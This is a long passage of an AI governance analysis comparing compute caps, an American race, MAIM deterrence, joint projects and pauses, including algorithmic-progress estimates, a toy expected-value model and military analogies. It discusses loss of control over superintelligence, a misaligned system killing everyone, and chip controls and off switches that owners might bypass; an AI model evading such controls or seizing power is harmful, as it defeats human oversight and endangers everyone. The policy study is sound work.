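The most serious technical objection to a cap on training compute is that effective compute can still grow through better algorithms, which make up the other half of Aschenbrenner's forecast. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, effective compute under a fixed cap can grow tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *g* years. That is 2.1 years at 3x a year and 1.3 years at 6x.

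The 3x figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is an improvement of 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x.

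Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress at 6x. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and placed 179 models on it. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes built to the same recipe, to measure how much ability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. They credited the remaining improvement in frontier models to algorithms. The rate was 9x when they looked instead at the models with the best algorithms at each date.

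| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range | Time until a fixed cap allows 10x the effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x | 2.1 years (1.4 to 3.9) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x | 1.3 years (0.6 to never) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best algorithms | 9x | 3x to 40x | 1 year (0.6 to 2.1) |

The ranges for the 2025 estimates are very wide because they rely on only twelve Llama models to estimate the value of compute. Two of the model families imply gains of 4x and 5x a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20x, a result the researchers distrust but cannot explain. Leaving it out gives a tenfold gain in about a year and a half. The choice of test can matter even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute required for a model that labels 60% of images correctly halves every 7.7 months,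 while the compute required for 88% halves in less than a month.

Even the slower rate would greatly weaken Aguirre's cap within a few years. At 3x a year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would after 4.8 years match a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch AI projected for 2030, that used the original methods. At 6x, this would take three years. Aguirre cites a rate of 2.5x a year from image recognition and writes that, if it holds for the most capable systems, a compute limit would "not be a useful one for very long".

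The MIRI threshold also looks less extreme once algorithmic progress is taken into account. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025, when the draft treaty appeared, was about as effective as GPT-4's run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was in March 2023. Developers under the treaty could probably still have built models about as good as the original GPT-4.

A cap on training compute would slow progress considerably, even though capabilities would keep improving under it. On the 2025 scale, GPT-5 is about 1.05 units more capable than GPT-4, and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that it would rise by about 0.3 units a year if compute were held fixed, so a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years instead of two. Their range for the fixed-compute rate is 0.1 to 0.5, however, and at 0.5 the cap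 would hardly make a difference.

All these calculations assume that algorithms improve steadily, which they may not. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Gains also depended on scale. At the performance level of a transformer trained with only 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together gave a gain of about 8x over the LSTM.

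That could help the case for caps, since a rule that keeps training runs small might also limit the gains from better methods. But those runs were a billion times smaller than the MIRI limit, so this is a weak reason for optimism. Uneven progress also makes a cap harder to manage. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2x, about two years of average progress, and that another innovation like it could arrive with little warning.

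### Lower caps, restricted research and controlled chips

Regulators could lower the cap as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The body would test models trained below the cap, so it could respond to their capabilities instead of guessing the rate of progress.

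The problem is that a falling cap would quickly reach ordinary computers. To cancel out a gain of 3x a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in 4.2 years, or in 2.6 years at 6x. That lower limit is a week's work for 16 H100s, which the draft now leaves unregulated. Regulators would then have to supervise universities and small firms, and Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually follow. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

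They therefore want to restrict the research itself. The draft covers methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training over many sites, and better AI chips. Officials would either ban each kind of restricted research or permit it under supervision. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would let the other half of the trend continue.

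They think it could work because few people do this research. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They cite two precedents, the 1946 US law that makes information about atomic weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, and the 1975 agreement among biologists at Asilomar to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

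Neither precedent fits closely. Few businesses needed the design of a bomb, but many could use a cheaper way to train a model. American courts have also never settled whether the atomic secrecy law violates free speech, because the government dropped the case that might have decided it.

Controls built into chips would make a cap easier to enforce. Aguirre describes chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence, or that connect only to other chips on an approved list. He believes that current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls. But Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass today's security features, and they expect mechanisms that could withstand a capable state to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and they might not find hidden chips.

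Other critics doubt that training compute is the right thing to limit. *The Limits of Thresholds*, from Cohere, an AI developer with a stake in the rules, argues that more compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk, since data, later refinement and how people use a model also matter. OpenAI's choice to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 supports the point. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That would justify Aguirre's registration rule at 10²⁵ FLOP but not a ban at 10²⁷.

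A supporter of caps can answer that compute doesn't have to measure risk precisely, as long as building superintelligence requires a great deal of compute. Scher and colleagues accept that this condition might fail. They cite OpenAI's reasoning models, which improve by using more compute when they run, as an early sign of this. They think the draft would probably be enough only if governments adopted it soon.

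These measures would also give governments a lot of power. Aguirre admits that national control over compute would look much like nationalising it, and the MIRI draft includes interviews with AI researchers and checks on where they work. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. Many readers will find that the greater danger, but the reply holds only if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it.

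### Unused compute

A pause may also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends, which critics call a compute overhang. During the pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. A developer can then use all of that progress in a single training run.

Suppose a pause holds the largest training run constant for three years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5x a year, so the hardware available for a run could grow about 16-fold. If algorithms improved 3x a year, they would add a factor of 27. The first run after the pause could then use about 420 times as much effective compute as the last run before it. That is 2.6 orders of magnitude, about half the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Without the pause, developers would have made the same gain over several models and could have learned from the failures of each.

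The size of the jump would depend on what governments stop. A research ban that worked perfectly would remove the factor of 27 and leave only the factor of 16. The MIRI draft would also slow hardware progress by banning research into better chips, but it would let factories keep producing existing ones so that people can keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues considered halting production or destroying chips, which would also lengthen the time a cheating state needs to build superintelligence, but decided that the benefit didn't clearly outweigh the downsides. A credible long-term cap might also reduce investment in chips, since companies couldn't use them for giant training runs, but demand for running existing models could easily make up the difference.

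The way a pause ends matters as much as its length. If an agency raises the cap tenfold at a time and tests the new models before the next step, developers can't use all the stored compute at once. Both Aguirre's agency and the MIRI council could do this. But if a pause collapses because a major power withdraws, the cap won't rise in steps, and several developers might rush to use their spare chips at the same time. The objection is strongest against short or fragile pauses and weaker against a durable agreement, which is also the hardest kind to get.

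### Giving up the lead

Supporters of an American race object that a pause hands the lead to whoever ignores it. Scher and colleagues largely agree if only one country pauses. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the US and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want a worldwide agreement with penalties, though they list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

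They answer that the lead isn't worth much for safety. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher argues that racing ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of up to two years, so part of this dispute is about how far ahead the US is. If the gap is six months, the US gives up little by stopping and China gains equal status in the agreement, but the US gives up a great deal if the gap is two years and growing.

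Aguirre's conditional pause limits how much of its lead the US could lose, because the US could resume if others refused to stop. Talks would have to move quickly, though. If the US led by six months, waiting three months for an answer from Beijing would use up half of that lead.

The narrow supply chain for AI chips also gives the US a significant source of leverage, according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay presents domestic regulation as more promising than international restraint, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

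Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, so they also sketch a six-stage route. Washington and Beijing would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to launch the first AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and would later tell each other about large training runs. They would start negotiating the ban on such runs only in the third stage. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP becomes three times as effective with each year the first two stages take.

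## The premises that lead from one forecast to four conclusions

Scher and colleagues want to stop large training runs because compute is growing so fast, and Aschenbrenner wants the US government to start the largest run of all for the same reason. Both read the trend correctly, but their policies come mostly from the claims each adds to it about what a lead is worth, what China would do and whether people could control the resulting systems.

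### What the forecast leaves open

The compute forecast doesn't determine which of the four policies to choose. Suppose someone believes that compute and efficiency will keep growing at roughly their past rates, and that capability will grow with them. They could still support or reject a race, deterrence, a joint project or a cap without contradicting themselves. Choosing one requires extra premises, meaning claims about the world or about values that the forecast doesn't contain. Each policy's extra premises are compatible with the forecast but not with its rivals' premises. For example, China can't both accept an American victory and bomb the data centres to prevent it.

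One of the four policies might still be clearly the best if governments knew which extra premises were true. The forecast is also somewhat relevant to the premises, because faster growth leaves less time to negotiate a treaty or study a new model. But two people who agree about the trend have no reason yet to agree about policy.

The philosopher David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. A conclusion about what a government ought to do needs at least one premise about what is good or right, so it cannot follow from a growth curve alone.

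Hume's is-ought gap explains only a small part of this dispute, though. All four camps would accept that governments ought to avoid human extinction and permanent tyranny, and that one value premise is enough to cross the gap. Adding it to the forecast still doesn't select a policy, mostly because the camps disagree about facts.

### Six premises and four positions

The table gives each camp's usual view, based mainly on Aschenbrenner for the race, Hendrycks and his co-authors for deterrence, Belfield for the international project, and the MIRI researchers for the cap. Writers within each camp differ.

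| Premise | US race | Deterrence | International project | Pause or cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More compute yields superintelligence | Yes, within a few years, through automated AI research | Yes, and the exact date matters little | Likely enough to prepare for, at a cost few can pay | Yes, so limiting compute can prevent it |
| A lead is decisive | Yes, perhaps even a lead of months | Yes, so no great power can tolerate a rival's lead | Possibly, so no single state or company should hold it | Only if the winner keeps control, which is unlikely |
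| Rivals would accept the leader's victory or attack | They would accept a deal once they knew they had lost | They would attack before the leader won | They would fear a shared project less than a national one | They would race or attack unless a treaty bound everyone |
| People can control superintelligence built at speed | Probably, if the lead leaves time to slow down | Probably not, once AI does all the research at full speed | More likely if no competitor forces the pace | No, and learning how may take decades |
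| Governments can verify and keep agreements | Not until the US has clearly won | Only with a threat of force behind them | Yes among partners, and later perhaps with China | Yes, if they start while chips are easy to find |
| How bad outcomes rank | Permanent dictatorship is among the worst | One state's monopoly and loss of control are both intolerable | Unaccountable power is a grave harm even if the AI is safe | Extinction is far worse than decades of delay |

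Only the ranking of outcomes is a value judgement. The other rows contain factual claims about technology and governments, though people may learn whether those claims are true too late for the answer to be useful.

One added premise rarely settles which strategy follows from a forecast. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both think that a lead in superintelligence could be decisive, yet Aschenbrenner wants to race and Hendrycks wants to deter racing. Aschenbrenner also uses the premise to argue against treaties. He notes that when the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat could gain little. If they had cut to almost nothing, one country could have overwhelmed the others with a crash programme. He thinks an AI treaty would be just as unstable if a few months' lead were enough to win. Someone who doubts that winning brings complete domination, as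 *Against racing to AGI* does, has less reason to race or sabotage a rival and more reason to expect a treaty to last.

Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, show in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* how much of the dispute concerns facts. They rate four possible futures on four risks. These futures include the present arrangement, with private companies and light regulation, but not a joint project.

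| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |

The halt is rated at least as good as every alternative on all four risks, so the ratings give no reason to prefer another scenario, however a reader weighs the risks. Anyone who wants a race has to dispute the ratings or bring in something they leave out. For example, the ratings assume that governments have managed to set up a halt, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult, and they don't count the benefits of AI that a halt would delay.

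Barnett and Scher also list the assumptions their plans depend on. One is that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because the first system will probably be misaligned and will kill everyone, whether Americans or Chinese build it. If that is true, it hardly matters for policy how bad Chinese domination would be. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable, so for him it matters a great deal.

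Critics of Aschenbrenner mostly dispute such premises rather than the compute trend. *The Leopold Model*, a review of his essay, treats his scenarios as possible but opposes pushing faster towards AGI. The reviewer says they disagree mainly about how often Aschenbrenner's recommended path ends in humanity's destruction. The reviewer adds that Aschenbrenner sees the danger too, but is more hopeful and knows of no better alternative. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he is too pessimistic about international cooperation and too optimistic that AGI won't lead to nuclear war.

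### The strategies that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject

Before proposing MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies, and their reasons reveal which premises they dispute.

Hendrycks and his co-authors first discuss a hands-off strategy, under which the US would require no safety tests, sell AI chips to any buyer and encourage companies to publish model weights. Supporters say AI helps defenders more than attackers, so there is little harm in rivals and criminals having it too. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI helps attackers more with the worst threats. Researchers need longer to develop a cure than an attacker needs to spread a new pathogen, and power and water systems often run outdated software because operators can't shut them down to fix it. The hands-off strategy is a fifth policy that fits the same forecast, and it depends on a premise missing from the table,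 that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

They dismiss a voluntary moratorium in which the great powers stop developing AI once it reaches a dangerous capability. They argue that armed forces want those capabilities and that, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. They add that states will break treaties not backed by the threat of force.

This argument works against a voluntary halt, but it doesn't apply to the MIRI draft treaty, which appeared later and includes inspectors and a threat of force. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think verification is impossible. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day check a data centre's code without revealing its secrets, and that states could eventually hold a joint off-switch. So they mainly disagree with Scher and colleagues about whether the treaty or the threat of force comes first.

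The third strategy that *Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes is a project that seeks a monopoly on advanced AI. The paper describes an American Manhattan Project in a desert compound that satellites could easily see and rivals could attack, staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese citizens. It accepts that superintelligence would bring enormous power, since MAIM depends on that premise, but it disputes that China would wait to be dominated. It also argues that automating AI research at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control.

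*Superintelligence Strategy* treats a CERN for AI as a variant of the monopoly strategy and sets it aside in one sentence because it has "gained less policymaker interest". That describes the proposal's popularity in early 2025 without disputing any of its premises. MAIM would also have done badly by that test, since governments weren't thinking in those terms either. The paper's main objection to a monopoly is also weaker if all the great powers join the project, because no rival is left outside to attack it. The objection would still apply to Belfield's allied partnership, which excludes China.

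### A calculation with invented numbers

A small model makes it easier to see how the premises interact. Every number in it is invented. Suppose an American planner gives each outcome a score:

- 100 if the US wins the race and keeps control of its AI
- 80 if a joint project succeeds
- 60 if a halt or a standoff lasts
- 20 if a rival state dominates the world
- 0 for a catastrophe, meaning loss of control or a ruinous war.

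The planner is unsure whether a race would lead to loss of control (probability *L*), whether an agreement would hold (probability *v*), and whether deterrence would hold (probability *s*). Each policy's expected score is the sum of its possible scores, each multiplied by its probability.

**Race = 76(1 − L).** The US has a 0.7 chance of winning, so a race that stays under control is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

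**A halt is worth 60v + 44(1 − v)(1 − L).** If the agreement fails, the US joins the race late against a rival that has been cheating, and the US chance of winning falls to 0.3. That race is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 if nobody loses control.

**Joint project = 80v(1 − L/2) + 44(1 − v)(1 − L).** The project still builds superintelligence, but the risk is half as large because no competitor is forcing the project to hurry. If the agreement fails, the result is the same as for a failed halt.

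**Deterrence = 60s.** A standoff that fails ends in war, which scores 0.

Halving *L* reflects a common argument for joint projects. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), companies say they would like to slow down and spend more on safety but can't because others would overtake them. A joint project removes much of the danger if hurry is the main cause, but halving the risk is far too optimistic if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence at any speed.

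Four different sets of beliefs give four different winners:

| *L* | *v* | *s* | Race | Deterrence | Joint project | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | **68.4** | 30.0 | 50.5 | 45.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 53.2 | 30.0 | **60.6** | 54.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 15.2 | 30.0 | 40.2 | **49.8** |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 30.4 | **54.0** | 29.1 | 30.3 |

Only the three probabilities change from row to row. The planner's values stay the same, and so does the forecast, since the growth rate of compute doesn't appear in any of the formulas.

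Racing is the best option in the top row by a wide margin, and it stays best until the estimated risk, *L*, reaches about 0.60. With *v* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.5, the halt is worth 18 + 30.8(1 − L) and racing is worth 76(1 − L). The two are equal when 1 − L = 18 ÷ 45.2, or about 0.40. The planner could therefore raise the estimated risk fivefold, from 10% to 50%, and still prefer to race.

That tolerance for risk comes almost entirely from the belief that agreements fail. If the planner thought an agreement had a 0.8 chance of holding, the joint project would become a better choice than racing once *L* exceeded about 0.09. In this model, whether a risk of losing control is acceptable depends on what the alternatives would achieve, so a 50% risk can be worth taking in one case and a 10% risk too high in another.

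The planner's values matter most when the probabilities give the policies similar scores. In the row where the joint project wins, lowering the value of joint success from 80 to 70 reduces the joint project's score to 53.8. The halt then wins with 54.2, and the race is only a point behind. If the planner thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction and scores it 0, the switch from racing to deterrence in the top row comes slightly earlier than before, at an *L* of 0.57, because a race can also be lost.

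The model assumes that deterrence always ends in war when it fails, which is a harsh assumption. If a failed standoff instead led to the same late race as a failed agreement, deterrence would score higher in every row. The winners would be the same, but with the beliefs in the top row, racing would lose to deterrence at an *L* of 0.44.

The model also assumes that the planner should maximise the expected score, which is a value judgement. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so no matter how high the score, they would refuse to race in the top row, where the chance of losing control is 10%.

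### A published model of the same choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when a halt would be in each state's own interest. A frontrunner state and a laggard state each choose to race or pause. In the model, pausing is safe and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* measures the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which can be much larger than 1. The odds of winning also depend on the size of the frontrunner's lead and on uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

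In a simplified case, a higher *W* favors racing and a higher *C* favors pausing. Suppose the frontrunner has paused, and the laggard is sure to overtake it if it races and lose if it pauses. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* to the laggard, and pausing is worth 1 − *W*. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the laggard should race unless a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If *W* is 0.7, that threshold falls to 3.7.

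Roussel and colleagues find four kinds of situation, depending on these quantities:

- Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both states pause, because a catastrophe would be so costly that racing gains them nothing.
- Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will race while it waits, so the result depends on trust.
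- The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to catch up.

Aschenbrenner's account fits the situation in which both states race. Supporters of a treaty usually think the world is in, or could reach, the situation that depends on trust, where inspections would help most. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium currently suits states only under limited conditions, but that those conditions are widening as fear of uncontrolled AI grows.

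The model leaves out sabotage and joint projects, so it can't compare all four policies. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Aguirre, who campaigns for compute caps, co-wrote it. But it reaches the same general result as the invented example. Whether a state should race depends on how much it would gain by winning and how much everyone would lose if control failed, and a compute forecast gives neither figure.

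### What the forecast does settle

No forecast settles policy by itself. A forecast that a hurricane will reach a city in two days doesn't logically imply that anyone should leave without further premises, such as that drowning is bad and the roads are usable. Nearly everyone accepts those premises, so nobody states them, and the forecast alone seems enough to justify evacuation. In the AI debate, experts dispute the missing premises, and different positions on them lead to policies that would undo one another. For instance, a government that hardens its data centres for a race weakens MAIM.

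The forecast does imply that governments have little time, since treaties take years to negotiate and the largest training runs may pass a proposed limit before one is agreed. A government that accepts the forecast can't reasonably plan to study the matter for a decade before deciding. This constraint applies to all four camps. Someone who expected the same growth to take 30 years could sensibly wait for better evidence about almost every row of the table.

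Short timelines can rule out a strategy without determining which of the others is best. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares a race by the US and its allies, a global moratorium, and what it calls cooperative development, in which governments regulate many developers and encourage them to build defensive AI. Cooperative development is closer to ordinary regulation than to a CERN for AI. The paper favors it if alignment is easy or transformative AI is decades away, but rules it out if timelines are very short, because the pressure to race or cheat would be too strong.

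With less than five years left, the analysis generally favors the race if alignment is fairly easy and the moratorium if it is very hard. If transformative AI could arrive as early as 2027, the case for a moratorium is stronger even when alignment is easier, according to the analysis, because societies would have no time to prepare for misuse. Aschenbrenner expects AGI at about that date but draws the opposite conclusion.

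Faster growth could push a planner toward or away from a halt. It leaves less time for alignment research, which raises the chance of losing control and strengthens the case for stopping, but it also leaves less time to build inspections, which lowers the chance that a halt would hold. In the invented example, raising *L* from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowering *v* from 0.8 to 0.5 makes the best choice less clear. The joint project goes from a clear win to a tie with the halt at 41, with the race close behind at 38.

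### Measures that several camps share

Some premises will stay unsettled for years, so measures that make sense under several of them deserve priority. Better security at the AI laboratories is the clearest example. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that without it the leading companies would leak the main ideas behind AGI within 12 to 24 months. Brundage's coalition would also begin with security. A halt needs it too, because a new group could use a stolen model to continue from where the leaders stopped. Barnett and Scher consider protecting algorithmic secrets important in all four of their scenarios.

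The camps want different amounts of security, however. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories that Chinese intelligence can't enter, whereas MAIM works only if rival states can still get in. By most accounts the laboratories aren't yet secure enough to keep out terrorists, so governments can agree now to reach that level. They would have to choose a strategy before raising security further.

Chip tracking has similar support. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers of advanced AI chips obtain a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and that trusted buyers report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, with the help of tamper-evident cameras. Chips could also time signals from known landmarks to work out their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell which country they are in.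 Hendrycks and colleagues think a firmware update could add such features to existing chips.

The same records would serve every camp except the supporters of a hands-off policy, who wouldn't want a register at all. A US racing China could use the records to catch chips headed there, and MAIM's supporters could use them to keep large clusters away from terrorists. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement depends on knowing who has the chips. So does any cap, because inspectors have to find hidden clusters. The difficulty is deciding who gets to read the records. An American register would help Washington control exports, but Beijing would have no reason to trust it as proof that the US was obeying a treaty. A government that might want a treaty later would do well to design the register so that foreign inspectors could check it.

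*Against racing to AGI* lists several forms of cooperation that states could pursue without a treaty, including joint work on safety techniques, ways to prevent severe misuse, and research on helping societies adapt to advanced AI. A racing government would hesitate to share safety methods that also made its rival's models more capable, as some do, but it would benefit if the rival were less likely to lose control of its AI.

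Barnett and Scher mainly ask for what they call an off switch, the laws, monitoring and technical means that would let governments stop dangerous AI projects everywhere if they chose to. They argue that people who doubt the danger of misaligned AI should support it too, because building it commits nobody to using it and it would also help against terrorism. Aschenbrenner and MacAskill both want the projects they favor to be able to stop. But a worldwide switch would let other governments help stop an American project, which someone who thinks a lead of months is decisive would see as giving up the lead.

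## How much power a lead would give and how rivals would respond

The arguments for an American race and for sabotage both assume that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower all the others. To do that, the leader would have to get far ahead in AI and turn that lead into military power before its rivals caught up or intervened.

### What the Gulf War can show

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive lead, in this case one of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops were well dug in. An attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers against such defenses, but the American-led coalition had about as many as Iraq or fewer. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people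 and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

He expects superintelligence to open a gap like that much faster, because billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a speed-up of at least ten times. Multiplying that speed-up by the length of the lead gives the gap, in years of ordinary progress, when the rival develops superintelligence too.

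| Lead on the calendar | Gap if progress is 10x faster | Gap if progress is 3x faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 3 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 6 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 9 years |

A lead of two or three years would match the Gulf War gap if Aschenbrenner is right about the speed-up. At three times the usual pace, even a three-year lead would produce less than half that gap. He also thinks "mere months" might be enough, but that relies on a different scenario, for which the Gulf War is no evidence. In that scenario, the first superintelligent systems, before anyone has deployed them widely, shut down enemy forces by hacking or threaten every enemy leader with small drones.

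The table also assumes that the fast progress continues. If instead the leader made ten years of progress in one year before returning to the normal pace, and a rival did the same six months later, the gap would reach five years after six months and stay there for another six months. By month 18 it would be back to half a year. The leader would have about a year to build and use new weapons.

Delaney, who supports the premise, suggests in response that the leader could use its advantage to interfere with the rival's AI development, so the rival might never go through its own explosion. He also expects many orders of magnitude of further progress in algorithms and chip production, so the fast period could last much longer than a year.

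The Gulf War is a poor guide in other ways. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, while a state with a new superintelligence would at first have only designs. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, much less than the "complete dominance" that Aschenbrenner predicts. The war is also a single, favourable case. American forces had far better weapons than their enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan too, and the US lost both wars.

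The Gulf War shows that a lead of two or three decades can decide a conventional battle without any miraculous inventions, but it doesn't tell us how long a lead in AI takes to become a lead in weapons, or whether such a lead would work against a nuclear power.

### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear weapons

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit deterrence with preventing total war between the US and the Soviet Union. Because deterrence rests on retaliation, the leading country would have a decisive advantage only if it could find and destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, or stop those the rival launched.

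Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI would likely let a country disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also says it might be possible to disable warheads remotely.

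His example of missile defence shows how high the standard is. When Iran fired 300 missiles at Israel, Israel and its allies reported intercepting 99% of them. That was a great success against conventional weapons, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the remaining three could have destroyed three cities. If failures are independent, a defence would need to stop each missile with a probability of about 99.97% to have a 90% chance of stopping all 300. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman observe that the US might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose even one major city to do it.

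A superintelligence might meet that standard. But an American president would have to trust a defence that nobody had tested in a real nuclear war, and China could respond to early signs of that defence by building more warheads.

Being first might also be less valuable if AI mainly puts destructive power into more hands, because the leader would still be vulnerable to states and groups that got similar tools later. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI will mainly do this or will change the nuclear balance. Aschenbrenner also fears this spread. He thinks North Korea, which the US believes has an active bioweapons programme, could use stolen AI to make up for its shortage of skilled scientists.

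### How long better AI takes to become power

A state with the best AI may not become more powerful until its firms and armed forces learn to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that this takes a long time because firms have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. The compute trend describes only invention, such as a new language model. In slides for a talk on the same thesis, Narayanan separates this from innovation, such as a code editor that uses the model, and from diffusion, in which people adopt the product and adapt their work to it.

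The labour market so far fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view. In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about the dangers of AI but accepts their economic argument. He pointed out that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. These figures describe the civilian economy under current models, so they don't show how fast a government would adopt a much better system if it thought its survival was at stake.

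In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, the two extend the argument to AI systems that improve themselves. They say faster progress in the laboratory wouldn't remove many of the limits on what an AI system can do, because those limits lie outside the system. *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, an essay from the same site, calls nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI, because an AI system's effects depend on the setting in which people use it and nobody can know them when it is released. If that is right, there is no point in a race to AGI at which the winner gains its power.

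The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) that diffusion matters more than invention in the contest between the US and China. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023 that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he called economic power the most "fungible" kind, because a state can convert it into military strength. On this view, a country could be months behind in AI models and still become stronger by using them better.

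Ding acknowledges in his testimony that the state that pioneers a method usually has a head start in adopting it widely. He adds that other states struggle to absorb foreign inventions without the tacit knowledge behind them, meaning practical skill that people don't write down. Aschenbrenner thinks tacit knowledge will hardly slow China down, because Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs. If Ding's point applies to AI, the American lead is safer than Aschenbrenner fears, which weakens one reason for the government to take over the laboratories.

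China's policy emphasizes diffusion. According to the HBS AI Institute, Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen find that China treats AI as an input to production that can reshape factories, robotics and logistics. In a Q&A for the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, Chen discusses their view that the American idea of an "AI race" has obscured what the two countries are competing over. If the Chinese government agrees with them, it might respond to an American lead in frontier models by putting slightly worse models into more factories rather than by attacking.

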